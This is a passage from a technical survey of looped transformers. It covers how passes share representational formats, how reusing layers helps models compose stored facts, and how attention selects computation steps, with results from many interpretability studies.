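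The exact pattern may depend on the text or on the measure. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* also applied the logit lens to Huginn-0125 with 16 passes, but on eight chat prompts. From about the third pass onwards, the top decoded token matched the token the model produced at 15% to 25% of positions, and the probability of that token peaked after the fourth core layer, where Lu and colleagues found the worst ranks. The two measures can give different results for the same layer because a few very bad ranks can dominate an average rank, and a few confident successes can dominate an average probability. By both measures, the profile repeats on every pass.

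Lu and colleagues looked for step-by-step reasoning. If the model solves 2 * 3 + 1 in steps, the intermediate result 6 should become prominent before the answer 7. They selected 67 questions that the model answered correctly and in which both results were single digits, then tracked the rank of each result using the lens suited to each layer. Both results rose quickly during the early passes, and on average the final answer ranked higher throughout. In most examples the two switched order around the sixth pass, which they did not explain.

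More passes did not make up for the lack of written steps either. Without written reasoning, the model solved 3.1% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K with 4 passes and 4.9% with 32, and it did not improve further with up to 256. With written reasoning and 64 passes, it solved 24.9% under strict scoring. None of this rules out hidden intermediate steps, which may take a form that neither lens can decode.

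### Stages that repeat within each pass

Ouro has no coda, so its looped stack must prepare the state for the output head. Blayney and colleagues used the logit lens to track this preparation on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They decoded the state after each layer application and checked whether the correct option scored highest. Within the later passes, accuracy started high, fell in the middle, and was high again at the end. The early layers of a pass move the state out of the format that the output head reads, and the late layers move it back.

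*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* measures this movement in the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro. At the ends of passes, the top token of the logit lens matches the token that the model produces at 64% to 71% of positions, compared with 1% to 7% in the middle of a pass. The output format is thus common to the ends of all four passes and almost absent in between.

Blayney and colleagues place the U shape in a wider pattern. Earlier studies of untied models had found that groups of layers specialise by depth, in what researchers call stages of inference. Some layers mainly gather information from other tokens, middle layers give the states that work best as a summary of the text, and late layers refine the next-token prediction. To measure the gathering, Blayney and colleagues took the entropy of each row of the attention pattern and divided it by the largest value possible. If position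 $i$ gives weight $\alpha_{ij}$ to position $j$, the entropy of its row is

$$H_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\ln\frac{1}{\alpha_{ij}}$$

and the largest value possible is $\ln i$. Their mixing score is the average of $H_i/\ln i$ over all positions after the first. A score of 0 means that every position draws on a single token, and a score of 1 that it draws equally on itself and all earlier ones.

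In the looped models, each pass repeated the whole sequence of stages, rather than the sequence being spread once over the unrolled depth. One pass of Ouro had a mixing profile much like that of an entire untied Llama model, although Ouro had learned it from scratch. Parcae's profile resembled that of a control model with the same architecture, trained with a single pass. In Retrofitted Llama, the prelude and coda kept the first and last stages of the original model, and the core repeated the middle ones. Huginn-0125 matched none of the untied models examined. The proposed explanation is that the normalisation of its residual stream suppresses the very large activations that usually drive these stages.

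A looped model can share a format across passes and still change format sharply within each pass, because every pass repeats the same stages. States at the same point in consecutive passes have been through the same kind of processing, unlike states at different points in one pass. A core that contains only middle stages has less converting to do on each pass than one that goes from word embeddings to predictions and back.

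### Reading the ends of passes in eight models

The ends of passes are the natural place to look for a common format. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (October 2026), Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues examined them in eight models: four versions of Ouro, Huginn-0125, a Parcae model, and two looped models converted from untied ones. They decoded the state after every pass with the model's own output path, including the coda where there is one. They argue that this involves no approximation, unlike the logit lens in an untied model, because every pass ends at the same place in the network as the final pass.

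Layers that read and write the same residual stream can still use different formats, as the rotating example shows. Looped models learn a shared format through training. Ouro's objective scores the prediction after each pass, while Huginn-0125, Parcae and other models trained with a random number of passes have to produce a usable prediction after any of them. Decoding the state of these models after an intermediate pass therefore gives the prediction the model would have made if it had stopped there.

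In six of the eight models, the top prediction for 76% to 89% of answer tokens did not change after the first pass. For these tokens at least, the output path reads the first and last states the same way. In the other two models, Huginn-0125 and LoopUS, only 33% of predictions had settled by then. LoopUS reached 96% after the second pass, while Huginn-0125 needed 8 to 11 passes to reach 90%. A prediction may settle late because the core had not yet computed the token or because the output path could not yet read it, and this measurement does not distinguish between the two.

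Running Ouro for more passes than it was trained on gives a rough test of how much the format depends on the objective. Olszowiec and colleagues used six passes instead of four and had each pass predict the next token of mathematics problems. The accuracy of the 1.4-billion-parameter model fell from 0.605 at its best to 0.580 after the sixth pass, so the output head could still read states from at least two passes beyond its training.

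They also checked whether the shared layers read successive states in the same way. They described each attention head in the core's last layer by eight statistics of where it attends, then divided how much a head's statistics changed between passes by how much the statistics differed between heads. The ratio ranged from 0.02 to 0.44, so heads largely kept their roles. This measure is coarse, because a head can attend to the same places while the values it copies from them change.

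### Moving probes and lenses between passes

The most direct test of a common format is to train a probe on the states after one step and apply it to the states after another. Balef and Eggensperger (2026), in *LoopICL*, did this with a small transformer for tables, which predicts the labels of new rows from labelled example rows. One version runs a single block about six times, and the comparison model has six separate blocks. They trained a logistic regression to predict the label from the states after one step and tested it on the states after each of the other steps.

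Probes trained on one step transferred well to other steps in the looped versions, but did little better than chance on other steps in the model with separate blocks. The states were also much more similar from step to step when the block was shared. In these models, weight sharing is associated with a format that a single probe can decode at several depths. The constraint on the core's input would not produce such a format by itself.

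How far the probes transferred depended on the size of the updates. The looped versions move the state $x$ only part of the way to the block's output $\tilde{x}$:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha(\tilde{x} - x)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, probes trained on early passes worked better on later passes than probes trained on later passes worked on early ones. The model kept its early features and added new ones that the early probes could not use. With $\alpha = 1/L$, where $L$ is the planned number of passes, the pattern reversed, and probes trained on early passes failed once the model ran for more than $L$ passes. Balef and Eggensperger suggest that the extra updates gradually overwrite the earlier features.

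Weight sharing may not fully explain the transfer. The looped versions were trained with a random number of passes between one and eight, so their decoder had to read the state after any of them, while the stacked model always ran to its sixth block. The looped model is also much smaller than typical language models, at about 3 million parameters. Each block of the stacked model does about a sixth of the processing, compared with a thirty-second for each layer of the 32-layer Llama2. A block that does a larger share of the processing may be more likely to use its own format.

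For language models, the closest equivalent is a comparison of Jacobian lenses. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* fits separate lenses that predict the state at the end of different passes, then compares their matrices at the same distance from the end. In Huginn-0125, the lenses for passes 8 and 12 have a cosine similarity of 0.9991, so one can replace the other. Shifting one lens by a single pass lowers the similarity to 0.43. In Ouro, the average similarity is 0.885 for matching positions, 0.716 for mismatched ones and 0.555 for random pairs.

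These lenses also assign each token a direction, the one in which changing the state most raises that token's score at the end of the pass. Nearly identical lenses give nearly identical directions, so in Huginn-0125 the direction for "Tokyo" at a given point in the core has almost the same average effect on the end of the current pass in pass 8 as in pass 12. The lens averages over many texts and captures only linear effects, so the effect in an individual text can differ.

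Even when passes share a direction for a concept, information may not travel along it from one pass to the next. The same study traced the concept of Italy in a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. In Ouro, the lenses detected Italy in the middle of both the second and third passes. But when a Jacobian lens projected the state from the second pass to the third, only about a tenth of the expected Italy component arrived, although 27% to 46% of the state's overall magnitude did. The concept survived projection within a single pass of Ouro and across 39 layers of the untied Qwen3.6-27B.

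The study's explanation, which fits the U shape found by Blayney and colleagues, is that Ouro converts its state into the format of output tokens at the end of a pass, and the early layers of the next pass convert it back. The conversion is nonlinear, so a linear lens stops detecting the concept at the boundary, even though the model represents it in similar directions on both sides. The test tracked only one concept, Italy, in one riddle, and it does not show whether the conversion carries Italy into the third pass or the third pass computes it again.

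### Residual connections, tying and training

Tying starts to align the passes before a model has learned anything. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-μP*, analyse a simplified network in which every step adds $cWx$ to the state $x$, with $W$ a random matrix and $c$ a small constant. Ignoring the effect of each write on later ones, $N$ steps with separate matrices add

$$c(W_1 + W_2 + \dots + W_N)x_0$$

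to the initial state $x_0$, while $N$ steps with one shared matrix add $cNWx_0$. Independent random vectors are nearly perpendicular in a wide network, so the first sum grows only as $\sqrt{N}$. The second grows as $N$. With 64 steps, that is 8 times the length of one write against 64 times. In actual transformers before training, Wang and colleagues found the writes of 64 separate stacks nearly perpendicular and those of 64 passes through one stack positively correlated.

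Training can strengthen this initial alignment or undo it. Sharing weights did not make the states in *ALBERT* converge, and the states in Ouro move out of the output format and back into it on every pass.

Residual connections probably account for most of the format that middle layers share in large untied models, where weight tying can't explain it. The Llama2 and Qwen3-8B experiments did not remove the residual connections, so this explanation rests on the argument that addition preserves directions rather than on a controlled comparison. The six separate blocks of the table model are a reason not to treat it as a general rule.

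Weight tying makes the format similar at the same point in successive passes. The match is close to exact in Huginn-0125 and looser in Ouro, and in both models the format still changes within each pass. Training objectives that apply the output head at the end of every pass contribute at least as much as tying to the head's ability to read the residual stream there. An untied model could also be trained with its output head applied to several layers. No experiment on a large language model has yet varied tying and the training objective separately, so there is no sound way to estimate what percentage of the effect comes from each.

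## Reading the state again with the same parameters

In a looped transformer, the core's second layer can apply a fact stored in its weights to the fourth layer's output from the previous pass. An untied transformer can't do this with its second layer, which runs only once, before the fourth. The clearest evidence that this difference matters comes from questions that require a model to combine two facts before writing anything.

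### A question that needs two facts

A common example is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To complete it, a model has to find that John Lennon performed "Imagine", then that Lennon's spouse was Yoko Ono. Researchers call each retrieval a hop and call Lennon the bridge entity because he links the two facts.

Suppose an untied model with 32 layers stores the fact linking "Imagine" to John Lennon in layer 8 and the fact about Lennon's spouse in layer 5. It can complete "The spouse of John Lennon is" because Lennon's name is in the text and layer 5 can read it. In the two-hop question, layer 5 has already run by the time layer 8 writes Lennon's name into the residual stream. The model fails unless a layer after layer 8 also stores the fact about his spouse. Real models spread facts over several layers and have to move the information about Lennon from the position of "Imagine" to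 that of the last word, but the same constraint on order applies.

Suppose a core of 16 layers stores the same facts in the same places and runs twice. Layer 8 writes Lennon to the state on the first pass. On the second pass, layer 5 can read Lennon from the state and supply Ono, so one copy of each fact is enough, whichever layer holds it.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for this order of events in six untied models. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata and removed those that a model could answer with part of the question missing. To see which entity a hidden state represents, they used a method from *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) that copies the state into a second prompt, which leads the model to describe the entity at that position. In the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B, on questions it answered correctly, the bridge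 entity first became readable around layer 8 on average, at the position of "Imagine", and the answer became readable around layer 17, at the last word.

### Back-patching

Biran and colleagues then studied questions that a model got wrong even though it answered correctly when asked for each fact separately. If the second hop fails because the model identifies the bridge entity too late, moving a late state to an earlier layer should help. Their method, back-patching, saves the state at one position in a later layer, runs the same question again, and inserts the saved state at the same position in an earlier layer. The computation then continues as usual, which imitates a second pass through some of the layers without retraining.

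| Model | Layers | Failures repaired at "Imagine" | Failures repaired at the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 63% | 62% |

These rates are what back-patching could achieve with the best choice of layers for each question. A question counts as repaired if any pair of source and target layers produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. Biran and colleagues do not offer back-patching as a practical way to answer questions, because the user can't know in advance which pair will work. Ghandeharioun and colleagues had earlier obtained a similar repair on a smaller task by moving the result of the first hop into a prompt for the second. This raised accuracy from 20% to 50%, compared with 36% when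 the model wrote out its reasoning.

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) dispute that models retrieve the facts in order. They applied the same decoding method to questions with up to four hops. In Llama 3 8B, the final answer to four-hop questions became readable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. When they could decode both, the answer came first in 37% of two-hop questions and 70% of four-hop questions. They propose that lower MLP layers recall many related entities at once, including possible answers, and that attention in deeper layers selects among them. On this account, back-patching works because the late state strengthens the early recall of the answer, and the bridge entity need not come first.

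Liu and colleagues did not test this interpretation with new back-patching experiments, and their other evidence is mixed. In GPT-J, the second model they studied, the first bridge entity still appeared before the answer in four-hop questions, at layer 5.4 on average compared with 9.5. Disturbing early states at the last few words harmed GPT-J's predictions more than disturbing the subject of the question. The effect was much weaker in Llama 3 8B, which showed the inversion most clearly, so the early answer may contribute little to that model's final prediction.

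On both accounts, lower layers can retrieve something from a late state that the upper layers failed to retrieve. The accounts differ on whether the model uses the bridge entity as an intermediate step. This is hard to test in pretrained models, because their training text may link the subject of a question directly to its answer. Researchers can control for that by training small models on invented facts.

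### Composing facts that training kept apart

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, found that untied transformers can learn to combine invented facts, but only through grokking. In grokking, a model starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training examples. Even then, the models failed to combine facts they had seen only in isolation. The researchers suggested sharing knowledge across layers to fix this.

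In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) tested this remedy with looped models. Their invented world has 2,000 entities, 200 relations and 40,000 facts, an average of 20 per entity. The training data included every fact on its own, along with 273,600 two-hop questions. These questions used only 95% of the facts, so the model never saw the other 5% combined with anything. The main test used nearly 2,000 questions that each combine two of these held-out facts.

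Each question has three tokens, an entity and two relations. The model must produce the final entity immediately, and the bridge entity is never a training target. Kohli and colleagues used a core of 4 layers with no prelude, coda or input injection, and trained separate models with 1, 2, 4 and 8 passes. The model with one pass, an ordinary 4-layer transformer, failed completely on the held-out facts. The model with two passes learned composition after about 7,000 epochs, or complete runs through the training data, and the model with four passes after about 2,000. The models first memorised the training questions, then learned to answer new questions about facts they had seen in other combinations, and only much later succeeded on the held-out facts.

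An untied 8-layer model served as a control for depth. It applies as many layers as the 4-layer core does in two passes and has twice as many layer parameters, yet it never answered a held-out question correctly, however long it trained. The logit lens showed that it could find the bridge entity but not the answer. Kohli and colleagues explain that training does not push the upper layers to store facts that never appear in a second hop. Activation patching also showed that, for held-out facts, the bridge entity became readable only from layer 7, which left almost no depth for a second retrieval.

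In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain the failure more precisely. They trained an 8-layer untied model on a similar task and varied which hop used a held-out fact. The model could handle a held-out fact in the first hop but not in the second. When it learns a single fact, its lower layers retrieve the answer, and its upper layers only convert that answer into an output. From layer 5 onwards, a linear map could reproduce this conversion almost perfectly. In a two-hop question, the upper layers have to use the bridge entity to look up another fact, which they never learned to do from the single-fact examples. Sharing parameters between the bottom four and top four layers turned the network into a 4-layer core run twice, and this solved the problem on all their test sets.

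### A second pass may fail to use the first

Even with access to the same parameters, the second pass may be unable to use the first pass's result. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) set a harder test than Kohli and colleagues did. They used two separate groups of 500 entities and trained the model on two-hop questions about only one group. The model saw every fact about the other group, but none of its entities served as a bridge. A looped model with two passes answered 71.1% of new questions about the first group and only 8.3% about the second.

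After the first pass, the output head gave the correct bridge entity a probability of nearly 1 in both groups, so the model had completed the first hop. But the state had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the bridge entity's embedding. The core had learned to look up facts from embeddings, which it received on the first pass, but on the second pass it received the same entity in a different form.

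Fu and colleagues tested this explanation without retraining the model. Between the passes, they took the state $h$ at the bridge position, found the token $b$ that the output head ranked highest, and mixed in that token's embedding $W_b$:

$$h \leftarrow (1-\alpha)h + \alpha\,\mathrm{norm}(W_b)$$

Accuracy on the second group rose from 8.3% to 25.9% with $\alpha = 0.1$, and accuracy on both groups approached 100% with $\alpha$ around 0.5. The core therefore already contained the facts and could retrieve them on the second pass once the bridge entity was in a suitable format. DiscoLoop adds a similar correction at every position, with a strength learned along with the rest of the model.

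### Longer chains of facts

Kohli and colleagues also trained models on longer chains, using a smaller dataset of 200 entities, 10 relations and 2,000 facts. They began with single facts and two-hop questions, added three-hop questions once the model reached 95% accuracy on new two-hop ones, and continued to longer questions in the same way. In an earlier version of the dataset, models trained on up to 40 hops appeared to solve 80-hop questions, but patching showed they were mostly inferring the answer from the last few relations. In the final version, each relation pairs every entity with a different partner, so the answer depends on the whole chain.

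A model trained with six passes learned chains of up to 13 hops and, with more passes at test time, solved some 17-hop chains. A model trained with eight passes learned chains of up to 16 hops and reached 24 with more passes. Extra passes at test time helped only models trained with more than four. When Kohli and colleagues limited every model to 12-hop training questions, the six-pass model reached 14 hops and the eight-pass model 19, so longer training chains did not explain the whole difference between them. Untied models with 8, 16 and 24 layers learned shorter chains than looped models of the same depth and did not generalize to longer ones. A later section covers comparisons at equal parameter count.

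These models handle more than one hop per pass, since six passes can cover 13 hops. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* examines how the six-pass model does this on ten-hop questions. Probes could read the intermediate entities in the order of the chain. To test whether the model uses them, the experiment replaced the part of a state that represents the current entity with the corresponding part from another question:

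$$h' = h + P(h_{\text{donor}} - h)$$

The matrix $P$ keeps only the directions that a probe uses to identify entities. The donor question started from a different entity but had the same relations left to follow. After one more pass, the next two entities usually matched the donor's chain. The final answer matched the donor's in 79% to 99% of cases, depending on the pass of the replacement. Replacements in random directions were far less effective from the second pass onwards.

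In a second version of the test, the donor had reached the same entity through different relations, and the model kept its original answer in more than 99.5% of cases. The shared layers therefore use an intermediate entity in much the same way however the model arrived at it, so one stored fact can be used in many different chains.

### Retrieval in a pretrained looped model

The Ouro models, which are four-pass language models trained on ordinary text, provide some evidence. Mu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, gave two of them short lists of facts about people, boxes and colours, followed by questions such as "What color is in Bob's box?" The facts were in the prompt, so the questions tested retrieval from the text, not from the models' parameters. After the first pass, both models answered at least 95% of one-hop questions correctly but only 58% and 65% of two-hop questions.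 After the third pass, they answered 94% and 99.5% of the two-hop questions correctly.

Every pass uses the same matrices to compute queries, so a query from the third pass can replace the query of the same attention head on the first. Mu and Wang made this replacement in every layer and head at the last position, leaving the keys and values of earlier tokens unchanged. They tested only questions that the model got wrong after the first pass and right after the third. They counted a question as corrected if the right colour scored highest of four after the first pass. The late queries corrected 90% of these questions in the smaller model and 97% in the larger. Late queries from another question corrected 24% and 21%, close to the 25% expected by chance.

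Unlike back-patching, this method used one setting for all questions, fixed in advance. Two untied models gained little from similar replacements, but their queries came from at most 16 layers higher, compared with 48 in the smaller Ouro, so the comparison doesn't show that weight sharing caused the difference. The effect was also much weaker on questions about real passages. In the larger Ouro, the late queries corrected 34% of failures on these questions, compared with 19% for queries taken from other questions. In the smaller Ouro, they had almost no effect.

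### Overthinking

Extra passes can also make a correct or improving answer worse, which researchers call "overthinking". *Loop, Think, & Generalize* measures this by the margin between the scores of the correct entity and the highest-scoring alternative. For every chain length, the margin rose with additional passes, peaked and then fell. Longer chains had lower peaks, which left their answers more vulnerable to further passes.

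*Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) traces the observation to Bansal and colleagues (2022), who prevented the problem in other recurrent networks with input injection and a different training procedure. It distinguishes the first pass that gives a correct answer from the point after which the answer stays correct. Kohli and colleagues found that input injection did not solve the problem in their task. Varying the number of passes during training helped more, presumably because it rewarded the model for keeping a correct answer as well as reaching one. A model trained this way lost margin more slowly, but it made no further gains on longer chains beyond 15 passes.

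They also tried stopping early. Their rule compares the model's output probabilities $p_t$ with those of the previous pass and stops when both of the following hold:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_{t-1}) < 0.01 \quad\text{and}\quad H(p_t) < 3$$

The first condition is met when the prediction has almost stopped changing, and the second when it is reasonably confident. The first condition alone often stopped the model too soon, while it was still uncertain.

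Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, attribute overthinking to noisy updates that overwrite correct intermediate results, so later passes work from a damaged state. Their design keeps a running summary of earlier states, and it continued to improve on difficult Sudoku puzzles beyond 20,000 effective steps. Overthinking also occurs in language models. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) reports that the loss of a 191-million-parameter looped model rose by 0.454 when it ran for eight passes, more than it used in training. The rise was only 0.060 in a design that replaces the ordinary residual addition between passes.

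Weight sharing therefore does not always cause overthinking, and the same design can behave differently from one training run to the next. Kohli and colleagues trained a five-pass model from five random starting points with a standard initialisation, and two of the resulting models showed no decline with extra passes.

### Untied models that compose facts

Untied models can also learn to combine held-out facts if the training data prepare their upper layers for it. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, trained an 8-layer untied model in a world of 200 entities and 20 relations. In addition to the usual examples, they presented every fact with a meaningless placeholder token in front, which moved the fact's relation to the position that the second relation occupies in a two-hop question. The model eventually answered all questions that combined held-out facts,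 though no such combination appeared in training.

The method had two further requirements. When Venuto and Venuto used the new format only for held-out facts, the model did not learn to combine them. They suggest that the facts that do appear in two-hop questions must also be in the new format for the model to connect that format to composition. The model also failed when they removed all two-hop questions from training. When only some of the held-out facts appeared in the new format, the model succeeded on only part of the test. In the larger world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations, the full method improved accuracy, but not to 100% within the available training time.

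Zhang and colleagues obtained a similar improvement by training only the upper layers of their untied model on single facts, supplied as hidden states instead of tokens. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that adding examples that map each entity to itself also lets untied models answer questions about held-out facts, but the models tend to learn a shortcut from the subject to the answer instead of going through the bridge entity. Success on new questions does not prove two-step retrieval in looped models either. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), which studies transformers with shared parameters, finds that a model can generalise after long training without necessarily using the expected circuit.

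Weight sharing is thus not necessary for composition, and the untied controls failed because of their training as well as their architecture. But sharing reduces the number of training examples needed. An untied model must learn to use a fact in its upper layers as well as its lower ones, which took extra examples of the held-out facts in the experiments by Venuto and Venuto. A looped model can use on a later pass what it learned from a single presentation of the fact, provided the state is in a format the core can read.

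### Detectors that work on every pass

The same reasoning may apply to a model's access to its own processing. Suppose part of a layer has learned to detect when two numbers disagree, perhaps from invoices whose stated total differs from the sum of the items. If the user writes "36 + 59 = 85", this detector could help check the claim, but the model has to compute the correct sum, 95, because it is not in the text.

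If the detector is in layer 5 of an untied model and the sum isn't available until layer 12, the detector runs too early to use it. A layer after layer 12 would need its own version of the detector, learned separately. In a looped model, layer 5 runs again on the next pass and can compare the computed sum with the number in the text. It can also respond to the effects of its earlier output. For example, if it detected a disagreement on one pass and later layers revised the sum, it could detect on the next pass that the disagreement was gone.

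In a simple case, a detector multiplies the normalised state by a fixed vector $w$ and responds when the result is large. A looped model computes

$$w \cdot n(h_0),\quad w \cdot n(h_1),\quad w \cdot n(h_2),\ \dots$$

with the same $w$ on every pass, where $h_t$ is the state that reaches the detector's layer after $t$ earlier passes. An untied model needs a separate vector at each depth, and each has to learn from examples in which the relevant property is present at that depth. The saving would be largest for properties that are rare in training, just as the untied models above failed on facts that they had never had to use in a second hop. A large untied model may well learn several versions of a detector for something common.

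This argument is inferred from the fact-retrieval results. None of those experiments involved training a detector for a model's own processing or asking a model to describe what it had done. Concept-injection experiments, in which researchers add a concept to the residual stream and ask the model whether it notices, come closer to a direct test.

In fact retrieval, Fu and colleagues found that a core could fail to use a bridge entity even when the output head decoded it almost perfectly. This suggests that a detector that learned from written numbers could also miss a computed number in a different format.

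The second limit concerns the source of a result. In the ten-hop experiment, the shared layers treated an entity the same way whichever relations had led to it. This is useful for looking up the next fact, but to report whether a name was in the question or inferred, a model needs to distinguish the two cases. A detector that responds equally to both would help the model report the name but not its source.

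## How the shared layers behave from pass to pass

Shared layers can carry out different steps on different passes, although the argument about detectors assumes that a layer does the same job every time it runs. Weight sharing fixes a layer's parameters, but its computation also depends on the state it receives. An MLP unit that stays at zero for one state can be active for the next, and each attention head recomputes its attention pattern on every pass.

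### Steps of uneven length

Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, examined this in small looped models that follow paths through a graph in which every node points to exactly one other node. The prompt lists the links, and the model must name the node eight links after a given start. Wu and colleagues trained models with a two-layer core, some with eight passes and others with six, and scored only the final answer.

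Applying the output head after every pass showed which node the model would have output at that point. In one walk by an eight-pass model, the decoded node mostly moved one link per pass. In another, it mostly moved two. The six-pass models had to cover eight links in six passes, and their decoded nodes moved at irregular speeds. When the models ran for up to 16 passes, the decoded node reached the target and stayed there. The same layers thus moved it one link on some passes, two on others, and none after it reached the target. These walks were chosen as representative examples, so they don't establish how common each speed is.

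To test whether the state selects the step, Wu and colleagues froze the core $F$ and trained a linear map $J$ to alter the state before one extra pass:

$$h_{t+1} = F(J(h_t))$$

The map changes each token's vector separately and cannot move information between tokens, so the core still has to find the next link in the prompt. Two maps were trained for a six-pass model that had finished its eight-link walk, one to make a seventh pass move one link further and the other to make it move two. On new graphs, an unaltered seventh pass moved one link in 48.2% of cases. With the first map, it moved one link in 99.6% of cases, and with the second, it moved two links in 98.2%.

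The control weakened with repeated use. Applying the one-link map before each of two extra passes led to the correct node in 93.6% of cases. On a separate set of graphs, accuracy had fallen to 56.3% by the third extra pass. This may be because each map was trained on states that no map had already altered.

The core's training also affected which steps a map could select. Wu and colleagues trained five pairs of eight-pass models, with both models in each pair starting from identical parameters. One model learned from the final answer alone, while the other also learned which node to reach after each pass. On a ninth pass without steering, the answer-only models stayed at the answer and the step-by-step models moved one link further. With maps, the step-by-step models moved one link in 100% of cases and two links in 13.2%, while the answer-only models moved one link in 66.5% of cases and two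 links in 50.5%. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the map selects from computations the core has already learned.

*Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* describes a core whose training included labels for the intermediate steps of problems that require applying a rule several times. Like the step-by-step models, this core kept applying the rule when it ran for extra passes. On problems that needed three applications, it ran for five extra passes. It had applied the rule again in 93.0% of the extra states, and only 1 of 384 states repeated the answer.

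### How attention patterns select the step

Wu and colleagues used activation patching to separate the effect of a head's attention pattern from the effect of the values it reads. Suppose in one run the model is at node C, the prompt links C to D, and the model answers D. In a second run, the model is at A, and the prompt links A to B and C to E. Without patching, the model answers B in the second run.

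Copying only the head's attention pattern from the first run into the second should make the head attend to the position of C's link but read the second prompt's value there, giving the answer E. Copying the head's whole output should give D. Pattern patches produced E in 77.8% of cases, and output patches produced D in 80.9%. Neither run produced E without patching, so the pattern patch had changed where the model attended without copying over the first run's answer.

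The 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro gave similar results after light fine-tuning on short texts in which a letter passes from person to person. The model had to name who held the letter after a given number of transfers. Pattern patches in sixteen selected heads on the fourth pass gave the predicted new answer in 71.1% of 256 cases, and output patches gave the first run's answer in 93.8%.

Attention patterns also accounted for much of the effect of $J$. In the graph models, Wu and colleagues swapped the second layer's attention patterns between runs steered towards one link and runs steered towards two. Patterns from the two-link runs raised the share of two-link answers in the one-link runs from 0.1% to 65.9%. The reverse swap raised the share of one-link answers in the two-link runs from 0.5% to 78.5%. In Ouro, applying a linear map before the second, third and fourth passes raised the number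 of correct answers to questions about eight transfers from 0 to 251 out of 256. Copying only the steered model's attention patterns into the unsteered model on the fourth pass produced 248 correct answers.

The graph results come from three models selected because they used both step lengths, and the effect of a patch varied among them. The results show that attention can select the next step, but not that it does so in every looped model. If attention also selects the step in larger models, a detector in the core could respond on every pass but influence the answer only on passes when a later head attends to its position.

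### How far each pass gets

Training determines how much of a problem one pass covers. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* studies this with sequences of reorderings. At each position, the model must output the single reordering that has the same effect as all those so far. Each answer depends on the one before it, and the correct answer at every position is known.

The trained models worked from left to right. The boundary between solved and unsolved positions advanced by a nearly constant number of positions per pass, $v$. To finish a sequence of $n$ positions in the $T$ passes allowed during training, a model needs to cover at least $n/T$ positions per pass, and the measured speed was close to this minimum:

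$$v \approx \frac{n}{T}$$

| Passes allowed for $n$ positions | Speed needed | Speed measured, four objects | Speed measured, $A_5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2n$ | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| $n$ | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $n/2$ | 2 | 2.00 | 1.90 |
| $n/4$ | 4 | 4.00 | about 2.5 |

The rule holds only within a range of speeds. On $A_5$, whose 60 reorderings are harder to combine, models fell short of the highest speed. On the simpler task of determining whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, they never went slower than 1 to 1.5 positions per pass, however many passes they had. The speed also changed when training continued with a different number of passes. Models that had learned $A_5$ at one position per pass sped up to two when they had to finish in fewer passes.

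A model with too few passes gets the later positions wrong, and running more passes can help. One group of models, trained on sequences of 32 positions with about eight passes, got 69% of positions right after 8 passes and 97% after 16. Accuracy fell to 78% after 48 passes, another case of overthinking.

*Inside the Loop* finds a similar adjustment with eight-link graph walks on 16-node cycles. It compares three models with an unrolled depth of 32, using probes to find when each node on the walk first becomes readable. With a 2-layer core and 16 passes, two of the three training runs examined moved about one link per pass and finished by the twelfth pass. With a 4-layer core and 8 passes, the model typically needed about two passes for the first link and later covered two links in one pass. With an 8-layer core and 4 passes, it covered several links per pass. The number of passes is therefore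 a poor measure of how many reasoning steps a model has completed.

### Telling one pass from another

A core that receives no pass number could still keep a count in the state. For example, it could add a fixed amount in one reserved direction on every pass, and a layer could respond to the total. Training isn't guaranteed to produce such a counter, so some designs supply the pass number.

The models in *Inside the Loop* do this by adding a learned vector to the state before each pass:

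$$h_t = F(h_{t-1} + \tau_t)$$

where $\tau_t$, the pass-index embedding, is the same for every text. *Recursive Scaling in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) derives the vector from the fraction of passes completed, so the signal stays in the same range when the total number changes. *LoopMTP* (2026) appends the pass index to each token's vector and uses separate normalisation parameters for each pass. In *On Expressive Power of Looped Transformers* (2024), a pass-dependent factor scales the output of the MLP, and a proof shows that this removes a limit on the functions that a strictly looped model can represent.

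Relaxed sharing instead varies the parameters themselves. Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *How to Loop Your Transformer*, gave each pass $t$ a small correction to the shared matrix $W$:

$$W_t = W + B_tA_t$$

Here $A_t$ and $B_t$ are narrow matrices with few parameters. In models of 300 million parameters, the corrections added 1.1% to 4.3% to the parameter count outside the embeddings. They improved predictions marginally with two passes and clearly with four and eight. An ordinary model with twice the depth did better still with a similar amount of training computation, but it had 51.4% more parameters.

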